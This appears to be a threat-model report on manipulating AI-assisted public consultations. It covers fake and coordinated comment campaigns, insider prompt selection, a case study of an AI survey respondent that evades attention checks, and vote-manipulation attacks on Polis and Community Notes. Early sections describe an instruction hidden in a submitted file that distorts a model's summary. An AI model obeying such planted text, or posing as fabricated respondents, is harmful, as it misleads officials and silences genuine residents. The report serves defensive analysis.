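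Hiding an argument can take fewer responses than changing the total. Say 210 of 10,000 respondents mention the dialysis clinic, which puts it just above the 2 percent a theme needs to appear in the city's summary. An attacker then sends 600 letters that don't mention the clinic, 240 in favour of the charge and 360 against. Support stays at 40 percent, so the dashboard looks normal, but the clinic falls to 1.98 percent and disappears from the summary.

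The cost of fabrication grows in proportion to N, but some other attacks cost the same however many people respond. One instruction hidden in a file might be enough to distort the summary of the whole consultation, if the model reads all the responses together or if the instruction's effect survives when the software combines partial summaries. In a case less favourable to the attacker, the model summarises batches of 500 responses separately, and the attacker needs a file with the instruction in each batch. The figures in the table rest on the assumption that every hidden instruction works, which favours the attacker.

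| Genuine responses | Fabricated responses needed to turn 40 percent into 50 | Files needed, one per batch of 500 | Prompts an insider has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 1 |

High turnout is therefore some protection against fabrication, but none against an insider.

### Prices and capabilities

A false identity on the city's form currently costs an attacker almost nothing. The city could require a code sent by text message, as most large platforms do, but attackers can buy these verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduces an index of their daily prices across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices of $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United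 States and $4.93 in Japan for the year to July 2025.

At those prices, 2,000 verifications would cost $200 in Britain, $520 in the United States and $9,860 in Japan. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90 percent with another. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the American bill would be about $580 to $2,500. These figures cover only the phone check, and vendors might not sell verifications for a small city's form. Even so, requiring a text-message code in Britain or the United States would inconvenience a paid firm but not stop it.

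*Defending against AI Lobbyists* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) predicted that AI lobbying tools would go mainly to the richest people and groups. That now looks wrong for writing and submitting comments, because a residents' association or an angry individual can afford the few hundred dollars it costs. Money probably still matters more for other lobbying, such as getting meetings with officials.

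Some of the demand in this market may be political. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp. The Cambridge team suspects that influence operations caused the rise, but prices don't show who bought the accounts, and the team found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. The team also says that states often use their own closed infrastructure, which a public price index would not cover.

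The observed uses of automated personas are more modest than the forecasts. The University of Cambridge cites a study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to run automated conversations. Schroeder and colleagues forecast swarms of thousands of personas that coordinate, settle into communities, vary their style to avoid detection and continually test which messages work. They call this imminent, so a threat model should record it as a forecast and give its date.

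Schroeder and colleagues also report that in 2016, 1 percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and that researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. The limits of that operation shouldn't reassure the city much, because a fabricated response affects the count even if it doesn't change anyone's mind.

A swarm needs feedback to improve. A dashboard that updates while the consultation is open would provide it by showing an attacker whether the false responses are getting through and how many more to send.

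### Insiders who choose the result

Whoever runs the analysis chooses the model, the prompt and the categories, and may not work for the city. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) describes arrangements in which a vendor controls the prompt templates and the public body receives the outputs without an audit trail.

Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to cause conspicuous damage, from insiders recruited by a state, a rival or a criminal group, who plant subtler faults. A consultation is probably at greater risk from a third kind of person, who may never think of what they are doing as manipulation. For example, an official who believes in the charge thinks the first summary is unfair, and rewords the prompt until she gets one that seems right.

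Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much an analyst's choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a wrong conclusion as feasible if at least one plausible combination of model and prompt produced it. By that standard, an analyst could find a statistically significant effect for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no true effect. The analyst could also hide 98.1 percent of the true effects and reverse the direction of 68.3 percent of them. Even honest analysts using the best models would reach a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of hypotheses.

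The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in that risk when no one was cheating. But even if prompts matter little on average, a cheat can try many and keep one that gives the wanted result. If each of 20 prompts had an independent 10 percent chance of giving that result, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Real prompts aren't independent, so the real chance would probably be lower.

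An insider has less room to manipulate totals for and against than to manipulate significance tests. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock to take part in a federal food-aid programme. They worded the prompt five ways and checked the answers against 150 comments labelled by people. Every combination of model and prompt identified support or opposition correctly at least 92 percent of the time. If the city's model were wrong about 8 percent of responses, and every mistake favoured the charge, measured support would rise from 40 percent to 48, still short of a majority. If true support were 45 percent, the same error rate would give the insider a majority.

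Themes are much easier to influence. In the same experiment, one model produced an average of 137 themes and another 237. An insider who wanted to hide an objection could pick the model that merged it into a broader theme. A fixed list of categories can also hide objections. When Najera and colleagues made the models choose from 17 categories written by experts, the deepest disagreements disappeared. They conclude that the list suppressed the disagreements without resolving them, because a comment that made several arguments still had to go under one heading. If the city's list has "health" but nothing on getting to medical appointments, the point about the dialysis clinic may be lost before any model runs.

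An argument missing from a model's output is weak evidence that an insider tampered with it, because models also omit arguments when nobody interferes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that model-written summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted feedback on US regulations, found that 60 percent of models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16 percent of people's claims. Only 0.8 percent of the models' claims came from personal experience. A log of every run would be better evidence, because it would show whether someone had tried 20 prompts and reported the output of only one.

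### Ranking the threats

A common way to rank threats is to score each from 1 to 5 for likelihood, effect on the decision and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. These illustrative scores are for the city.

| Threat | Likelihood | Effect on the decision | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider tries prompts until one suits | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| An instruction hidden in a file | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
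| 2,000 fabricated responses | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| False claims planted for the chatbot | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Junk sent to swamp the staff | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The planted claims score 1 for effect because the councillors will have voted before the city trains the chatbot. In a threat model of the chatbot, the claims would score much higher.

The products look more exact than they are. Changing the insider's likelihood from 2 to 1 lowers the product to 20 and moves the insider from first place to third, yet the city has no data for choosing between the two ratings. Mateski and colleagues cite the security writer Andrew Jaquith's point that subjective scores are still only ratings when expressed as numbers. An attack rated 4 for likelihood isn't necessarily twice as likely as one rated 2, so the product has no clear meaning.

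Records of past attacks can make the scores less accurate, because they include only the attacks that somebody noticed. If there are 100 fabrication campaigns and 100 cases of insider manipulation, and officials discover 50 of the campaigns but only two of the insider cases, fabrication will look 25 times as common. An analyst who estimates likelihood from those records will give insider manipulation a low score because it is hard to detect, which partly cancels its high score in the detection column.

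A record with no detected attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When something has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A city that has found no manipulation in 30 consultations can therefore rule out only rates above about 10 percent. If its checks would catch just one attack in five, that limit rises to nearly 50 percent.

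The city would do better to keep the three scores separate and note the evidence behind each than to multiply them. There are recorded cases of fabricated responses, including in the British tobacco and vaping consultation. Experiments show what insiders could do, but not how often they do it, and the evidence for adaptive swarms is a forecast. Instead of arguing further over whether the insider deserves a 1 or a 2, the city could more usefully have someone outside the project run the same 10,000 responses through a second model and compare the themes.

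## Fake and coordinated submissions

To fake public support for the city's car charge, an attacker would obtain names, write varied text, submit it, and then cite the number of submissions as public opinion.

### How a false campaign works

Someone filing fake submissions can invent names for free, but the names and addresses of real residents are more likely to pass if an official checks them. Marketing firms collect these details through prize draws and discount offers, thieves post them online after data breaches, and advocacy firms keep lists of people who joined earlier campaigns.

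The attacker then needs letters that make the same point in different words, because software can group 2,000 copies of one letter in seconds. Older programs swapped phrases in and out of a template, which left patterns an analyst could find. A language model can write one letter as a retired nurse and the next as a shopkeeper worried about deliveries. Honest campaigns want variety too, because officials tend to discount form letters. Wilkins, in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, reports that the advocacy platform CiviClick advertises an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" messages.

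The attacker can submit the letters through the public form a few at a time, or send them through a campaign platform. Using a platform makes them somewhat less suspicious, since officials are used to getting thousands of genuine letters from the same sender.

Finally, the attacker or the client who paid has to use the total, by telling reporters and councillors that residents want the charge and citing the city's own dashboard as proof. This can work even if nobody at the city has read any of the letters.

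### 22 million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking, slowing or charging extra for particular websites. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General investigated, and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, and that one 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million against it. About 1.6 million more, also against repeal, came from a source that the investigators couldn't identify. Slightly more of the fake comments therefore opposed repeal (about 9.3 million) than supported it (about 8.5 million), and only about 4 million of the 22 million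 comments were possibly genuine. Law & Crime attributes about 40 percent of the fake comments to the industry campaign, but 8.5 million is nearly half of the 18 million fake comments and about 40 percent of the whole docket.

Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 49 cents per fake comment. Three of the country's largest broadband companies provided most of the money, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). The group aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he already favoured.

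The campaign nominally planned to recruit real supporters. It hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers, to invite consumers to join the campaign alongside offers such as discounted children's films and free trials of male enhancement products. Nearly every lead generator skipped the invitation and made up the responses. Some copied names and addresses they already held, and one used details that thieves had stolen and posted online. One comment used the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

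The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. The investigators did say that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. A threat model should allow for cases where a client pays for a large number of submissions, a contractor several steps away fabricates them, and the client can truthfully deny ordering forgeries.

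The penalties were imposed on the lead generators and varied widely. Fluent, responsible for about 4.8 million comments in the docket, agreed to pay $3.7 million, or roughly 77 cents per comment. Insurance Journal (2023) reports on a second group of settlements, in which Lead ID paid New York $30,000. Lead ID had fabricated responses for 1.5 million people in the net neutrality campaign and more than half a million in other campaigns, so its penalty came to about 1.5 cents per person. The same companies had also produced more than a million fake comments for other rulemakings.

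None of this required a language model. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021) argued that investigators caught the scheme because it was crude, and that AI would make later schemes harder to spot. The lead generators' use of real people's names would have been a problem even if they had written the comments better.

### Southern California and CiviClick

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to move households from gas heaters to electric ones. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, all of which came through the company CiviClick. An ordinary agenda item gets fewer than ten emails. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, and he has not said who paid him.

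In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura describes oddities that the district's staff noticed. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several messages that appeared to come from different people shared one CiviClick address. The shared address alone is weak evidence of fakery, because a platform may send genuine letters that way, but the email to the executive officer suggests that its supposed author had not read it.

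Staff then wrote to 172 people named on the comments. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Reports of this check describe its result differently. The original investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, reports that at least three people denied writing their comments. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the California Air Resources Board, wrote in a Los Angeles Times opinion article that a majority of respondents denied it. Both accurately describe the same five replies, but a reader of the opinion article could easily conclude that most of the 20,000 comments were forged.

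Five replies can't support that. Even if they came from a random sample of the senders, the true share who would deny writing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone who never wrote might delete the district's email as spam or might be angry enough to answer at once. If all 167 people who didn't reply had sent their comments, 2 percent of those contacted would deny writing. If none of the 167 had, 99 percent would. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, suggested that the three people who denied writing might have forgotten, which is possible after most of a year. The district said there were too few replies to draw a conclusion.

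AI's role in the campaign is just as uncertain. After the investigation appeared, Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that AI had not written these letters, though the company uses it on other campaigns and elsewhere in its product. He cited confidentiality agreements when asked how the comments were generated and how the company found the people named on them. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of the denial. No published evidence settles the matter, but the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) presents more than 20,000 "AI-generated comments" as fact.

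Klink's account points to a risk that doesn't depend on AI. He said CiviClick had guaranteed him results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach. Clevinger said the company contacted more than half a million people, so about one in 25 had to send a message for it to meet its targets. That could have happened honestly. But a contractor that has promised a number of messages has a reason to fill any shortfall with fake ones, as the lead generators' conduct in 2017 showed, and a client who checks only the number won't notice the fakes.

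### The Bay Area, Ohio and Oklahoma

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air district was considering when to enforce a rule phasing out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters urging more economic analysis came from Speak4, a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid for them. Speak4 advertises its AI features, but as with CiviClick, that doesn't show whether AI wrote the letters. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent them.

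Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, and the Council did not answer questions about what the money was for. The press had already reported the ten denials in March, before that quarter began, so the gift is poor evidence that Chevron paid for those letters. It is better evidence of an interest that residents and regulators would have wanted to know about.

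In Ohio, the suspect comments concerned the Crossroads Solar project, a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County. WYSU (2026) reports that a vice president of the developer, Open Road Renewables, found at least 34 comments whose authors had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county. The developer had a motive to discredit its opponents, but the news outlet Canary Media checked the names independently. According to Solar Builder's *Did fake public comments cancel a 94 MW Ohio solar project?*, Canary Media looked up all 34 names in voter records and a telephone directory and could match only one to its stated town. It also found seven newer comments that looked fake.

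Renters, recent arrivals and people who don't vote are often missing from such records, so a failed search doesn't prove that somebody is fictional. But missing records can't easily explain 33 failed searches out of 34. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the comments, and 41 comments are few enough to write without it.

False submissions can also favour development. In Coweta, Oklahoma, council members received nearly 300 almost identical emails supporting a data centre. According to The Blaze's *Nothing says fake grassroots like an email from a corpse*, an opinion column hostile to the project, the vice mayor contacted one supposed sender, who said he hadn't written the email and opposed the data centre. Another email came in the name of a council member's dead relative. Officials in a small town know the people named on their mail, which gives them a check that staff serving 17 million people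 don't have. It is not known who sent the emails.

### Two experiments with machine-written answers

The field cases leave AI's role unclear, so the better evidence about what it can do comes from experiments. Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, ran the best-known early one in 2019. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* describes how he trained GPT-2, a now very outdated language model, on earlier comments about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. He then used a bot to submit 1,001 of the model's comments to a federal website collecting views on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid.

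The site accepted all the comments Weiss had generated with GPT-2, and they made up 55 percent of the 1,810 received. He then told the agency what he had done and withdrew them so they wouldn't affect the decision. When he asked people to sort a selection of human and machine-written comments, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since any free chatbot writes better than GPT-2 did, but it established three years before ChatGPT that readers couldn't be relied on to notice machine-written comments.

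In a later experiment, described in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent roughly 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators, who did not know they were being tested. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, wrote others. The reply rate was only about two percentage points lower for the machine-written emails. The replies show that staff spent time on these messages, but not that legislators believed the senders were real, since offices often answer everything.

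Surveys need a different test because a respondent must answer dozens of questions consistently and pass attention checks. Attention checks catch people who click without reading, for example by telling them to choose "strongly disagree". Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI respondent for such a test and reported the results in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025).

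His program gives a language model a persona with an age, sex, income, education and politics, and records its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It pauses for as long as a person of that education might take to read the question, moves the mouse, and types open answers one key at a time, with typos and corrections. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. Some survey designers set tasks that are easy for a machine but not for a person, such as quoting a long legal text from memory, and the program usually responded as if it couldn't do them.

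Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers from such respondents, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls taken shortly before the 2024 US presidential election.

Those numbers are startling mainly because the polls were so close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a two-point lead is 30 people, so 30 fake answers for the trailing candidate produce a tie and a 31st puts that candidate ahead, which matches the result from the influence formula. Erasing a ten-point lead would take 150 fake answers. The ordinary margin of error in a poll that size is about two and a half points, so a careful reader would already have treated the two-point race as undecided.

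The attention-check result is the more serious one for researchers because it removes a safeguard that many of them relied on. It shows what a program can do once it is inside a survey, but not how many such programs are taking surveys. That number depends on how hard it is to open accounts with the companies that recruit and pay respondents. The city doesn't require such an account, so anyone attacking its consultation could use far simpler software than Westwood's.

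### Where legitimate help ends

Campaigners defend templates and software by saying that most people lack the time or confidence to write to a regulator. Klink said the Southern California campaign used CiviClick to explain the rules' cost to residents and "make it easy for them to voice their concerns". An environmental group could say the same of its form letters. Planning Magazine notes that AI tools should, in theory, help people sharpen an argument they already hold, but that others could use them to mass-produce low-value commentary.

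The critics' best-supported complaint is about consent. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign* (2026) quotes a Sierra Club organiser who objects to messages that use "real people's identities without their knowledge or consent". Few campaigners would openly defend that, but they and their critics disagree about what counts as consent when the process is mostly automated.

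Four residents' names appear on letters against the car charge. The first resident wrote hers with a chatbot and read it before sending. The second signed a template on a campaign's website. The third ticked a box a year ago allowing a group to "speak out on my behalf", and has never heard of the charge. The fourth only entered a prize draw. The city should count the first two letters and treat the fourth as falsely attributed. The third is harder to classify because the group has some permission, but the letter is evidence of the group's view rather than the resident's, since the resident may have no view on the charge.

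Automatic rewording complicates the second case. If a resident approves one letter and the platform rewords it so that no two letters look alike, she has agreed to the position but not to the words. If the rewording adds a false personal detail, such as a sick child or a job in the affected area, the letter is deceptive even though she exists and opposes the charge. A workable rule is that the named person must see and approve the final text, whoever or whatever drafted it.

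Hidden funding is a separate complaint from fake submissions, and critics weaken their case when they confuse them. A homeowner who dislikes the cost of a heat pump still dislikes it if an oil company paid for the advertisement that prompted her to write, so her letter should count. But hidden funding can make it look as if thousands of people complained spontaneously, which a regulator may take as a sign of how strongly they feel. Disclosing the sponsor would correct that impression without discarding anyone's opinion.

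Klink and CiviClick won't say who paid in this case or how they found the people named. Klink could reasonably answer that regulators have never required every environmental group to list its donors beside its members' letters, and that a new rule should apply to both sides. That would support requiring disclosure from everyone, but it doesn't explain their refusal in this case.

### Does volume change decisions?

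Campaign firms sell volume on the promise that it works. The five cases give that claim mixed support.

| Case | Suspect submissions | Evidence that names were false | What AI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Nearly 18 million | An official investigation | No known role | The FCC repealed the rules |
| Southern California, 2025 | More than 20,000 | Three denials among five replies | Disputed | The board rejected the rules, 7–5 |
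| Bay Area, 2026 | At least 85 | Ten denials | Unclear | Staff proposed a year's delay |
| Ohio, 2026 | 41 | Searches confirmed one of the first 34 names | No known role | The state board refused a permit |
| Coweta, Oklahoma | Nearly 300 | One denial, one dead man | Unknown | The developer gave up |

The volume of emails most plausibly mattered in Southern California. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick made "the ultimate difference", but as a consultant he had good reason to exaggerate. In the same period, the gas utility and its allies were urging mayors and other officials to oppose the rules. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups did so. One board member who voted no explained that the rules would raise the price of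 household appliances. The rules would have passed 7–5 if two members had switched their votes, but nobody has published evidence that the emails swayed any particular member.

In Ohio, by contrast, a vote by one township's trustees, rather than suspect comments, appears to have led the state's Power Siting Board to block a large solar farm. The board's staff had supported the project until the trustees, who had been neutral, voted 2–1 against it. Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* reports that the board acknowledged the suspect comments but found substantial opposition without them. The board's account of united local opposition is still open to doubt, because the developer found that nearly half the comments from nearby towns supported the project once it removed duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable ones.

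In the net neutrality case, the FCC repealed the rules even though nearly a million more of the fake comments favoured keeping them than repealing them. The chairman didn't need persuading, and the industry group wanted the comments so that he could cite them. In Coweta, the false letters probably hurt the project. Its developer abandoned it after residents protested and officials began asking about the emails.

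These cases, and research showing that campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency rarely obtained the changes they wanted, suggest that the number of submissions matters most when elected or politically appointed members face a close vote and can cite public feeling as a reason. It matters less when staff must justify a technical rule in writing. The city's councillors are in the first situation.

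### Flooded staff and genuine surges

A flood of submissions does damage even if it changes no votes, because staff have to process it. If a city officer spent two minutes on each of 20,000 letters, they would take 667 hours, or nearly 18 weeks of full-time work. Checking the senders is slow too. At the 3 percent reply rate seen in Southern California, the city would have to write to about 3,400 people to get 100 answers.

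Grouping software removes most of the reading if the letters are copies. Varied letters take more work, especially if each raises a different plausible objection, because an agency that must answer significant points can't safely ignore any of them. Suppose an attacker has a model write 500 letters, each citing a different clause, street or traffic figure, and an official needs half an hour to establish that each one is baseless. Checking them all takes 250 hours, which is more than a third of the time needed for the 20,000 letters, though there are only a fortieth as many.

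Genuine submissions can arrive in much the same pattern. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies, received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and about 3.2 million in 2024, most of them about credit reports. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by late 2024 people had used language models for about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the bureau. The method compares word frequencies across many complaints, so it can't identify which ones a model helped to write, and it doesn't show how much of the rise in complaints AI caused.

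An alarm set to go off when submissions double, or when their wording becomes more alike, would have flagged this surge as an attack, but many of these people had errors in their credit files and got help with a letter. The credit-reporting industry has long complained that credit-repair firms file many disputes on customers' behalf, which raises the same question about consent as a campaign platform does. The bureau can answer that question more easily than the city, which has no record of who drives into its centre. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which can usually say whether the person is a customer.

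## Manipulating votes and ratings

Votes are easier to fake than letters because they contain no text to write or vary. They also leave less evidence, since a fake "agree" looks the same as a real one, while a fake letter may contain a mistake that an official notices, such as thanking the wrong person.

The simplest voting systems add up the votes and report a percentage. Others fit a statistical model to the votes and report its estimates, such as the strength of each chatbot on a leaderboard. In a Sybil attack on either kind of system, one person uses many accounts to vote through the voting screen. Each fake vote adds one to the total in a plain count, and the influence formula gives the result. In a fitted model, a fake vote can also change how the software interprets everybody else's votes.

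### How Polis turns votes into groups

Suppose the city runs the voting part of its consultation on Polis. Polis stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. A cell holds 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Many cells are empty because few people vote on every statement. Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse*. The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 32.5 votes per participant. The software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.

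It then reduces the matrix to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. Each participant becomes a point on a flat map, close to people who voted similarly. The k-means method then divides the points into groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. Polis reports between two and five groups.

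Finally, Polis looks for statements that have support in every group, which it calls group-informed consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes these as opinions with a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. With two groups, the score is:

```
score = (agrees in A + 1) / (votes in A + 2)
        × (agrees in B + 1) / (votes in B + 2)
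```

The added 1 and 2 smooth the rates, so a single agree vote counts as two-thirds support instead of 100 percent. Because the score multiplies the rates, strong support in one group can't make up for weak support in the other.

### What forty fake accounts can do

Suppose group A mostly favours the car charge and group B mostly opposes it. On the statement "Bus fares should come down before the charge starts", group A cast 100 votes, 80 of them to agree, and group B cast 60, 20 of them to agree. An attacker with 40 fake accounts wants the statement to look like common ground.

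| Fake votes | Group A | Group B | Overall agreement | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 100 | 20 of 60 | 62.5% | 0.27 |
| 40 agrees in A | 120 of 140 | 20 of 60 | 70% | 0.29 |
| 40 agrees in B | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 70% | 0.47 |

The fake votes have the same effect on a plain count in either group, but in group A they barely change the consensus score. Even a million fake agree votes there could not lift the score above 0.34, which is group B's smoothed rate. Under bridging, the attacker therefore has to make fake accounts that pass as members of the other group.

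This protection is weakest when one group is small, because the score gives every group equal weight and each account in a small group therefore counts for more. If only six people in group B had voted, two of them in favour, the score would start at 0.30, and four fake agree votes in B would raise it to 0.46.

Bridging also helps much less against an attacker who wants to lower a statement's score. A statement that 80 percent of each group supports (80 of 100 in A, 48 of 60 in B) scores 0.63. Forty fake disagree votes in B reduce the score to 0.38, and forty in A still reduce it to 0.45. An attacker can therefore wreck a compromise with accounts that vote with their own side throughout.

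### When the groups can move

The example treats the groups as fixed, but Polis calculates them from the same votes that the attacker is faking. The attacker can't simply assign an account to group B. If the account votes only on bus fares, the software fills in averages for the other statements, and the account will probably end up near the middle of the map. To get into B, it has to vote as B's members do on other statements too. At the median of 32.5 votes per participant, forty convincing accounts need about 1,300 votes instead of 40. Most of those votes support B's positions, which the attacker may oppose. The attacker can easily learn how B votes, since Polis shows participants a summary of the groups.

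If the forty accounts vote too much alike, the software may put them in a group of their own. The score is then multiplied by a third factor, 41/42, which lowers it from 0.27 to 0.26, so the attack fails even though all forty fake accounts voted "agree".

But an attacker might also change the score without voting on the bus statement. Suppose fake votes on other statements make an unrelated disagreement, perhaps about cycle lanes, the main division on the map. If each new group contains half of A and half of B, the bus statement has 50 agrees from 80 votes in both, and its score rises to 0.39 even though nobody has changed their mind about bus fares. An attacker would find it hard to aim this precisely, but the calculation shows that a statement can look like common ground because the software no longer separates the people who disagree about it.

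Such interference is hard to detect because the groups are somewhat unstable even without it. Polis updates them as votes arrive, starting each update from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched Polis's in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. A city that got a different number on a second run would therefore have little reason to suspect an attack. Gelauff recommends that organisers clean the data and run their own analysis after voting closes. This would also stop accounts the city has since removed from influencing the groups through earlier updates.

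Grossi (2026) complains in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that there has been almost no research on which algorithms deliberation platforms should use. This matters for any defence that depends on grouping, because a poor grouping method weakens the defence.

Polis also uses votes to decide which statements to show people next, and this gives an attacker a cheaper target. Gelauff derived the weight of each statement from the source code:

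```
weight = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²
```

Here p is the smoothed share of passes, a the smoothed share of agrees, S the number of votes, and E the statement's distance from the centre of the map. A higher weight makes the software more likely to show the statement. If E stays the same, five early passes cut a new statement's weight at least 150-fold, while five disagrees cut it only about 13-fold. A few fake accounts could vote "pass", the least suspicious option, and bury a statement before most residents saw it.

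This attack would not have worked between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug disabled these weights and made Polis show statements at random.

### Bridging on Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. It uses bridging without sorting people into groups. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the algorithm models it as:

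```
predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)
```

The first term, μ, is the overall mean. The rater's intercept, i_u, measures how generous that rater is, and the note's intercept, i_n, measures how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on the same viewpoint scale, with opposing sides at positive and negative values. When both factors have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating.

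The algorithm chooses the values that best fit the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors, so the model tends to attribute a high rating to shared viewpoint before attributing it to the note itself. Under the basic rule, X shows a note only if its intercept, i_n, is above 0.4 and its factor, f_n, is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Two invented notes show the effect, assuming μ is 0.17 and raters are of average generosity. A partisan note has an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.8. Raters on its side, with a factor of 0.5, should rate it about 0.67, and raters on the other side, with a factor of −0.5, should rate it about −0.13, which is effectively zero. A neutral note has an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of zero, so both sides should rate it about 0.62. The partisan note's supporters rate it slightly higher than either side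 rates the neutral note, but X shows only the neutral note. A hundred fake accounts that always rate with one side would mostly make the partisan note look more partisan.

Attackers who want to suppress notes are more likely to succeed. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated data, because nobody knows how helpful real notes truly are or what motivates real raters. Each full-sized dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed across notes as they are on X.

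Bad raters in the simulation marked down helpful notes and otherwise behaved normally. When about 12 percent of raters did this to every helpful note, without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. When bad raters targeted only one side's helpful notes, it took about 20 percent of raters to suppress them all, and the other side's notes were unaffected.

Attackers needed between 5 and 19 percent of raters to suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes, depending on how the honest raters behaved. They needed fewer when honest raters were polarised or rated mainly notes from one side, whether their own or the other.

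The collapse is sudden because the filter meant to prevent it stops working once there are enough bad raters. The algorithm discards raters unless at least two-thirds of their ratings match its own verdicts on the notes. When there are few bad raters, they disagree with the verdicts and the filter removes most of them. Once they make up around 12 percent of raters, they start to change the verdicts, so their ratings match and the filter keeps them.

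The algorithm made many mistakes even without bad raters. It failed to publish roughly 30 to 40 percent of helpful notes in the baseline simulation, and over 80 percent when raters varied widely in generosity. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3 percent. The smaller test used somewhat different settings, but the gap suggests that sparse ratings cause many of these failures.

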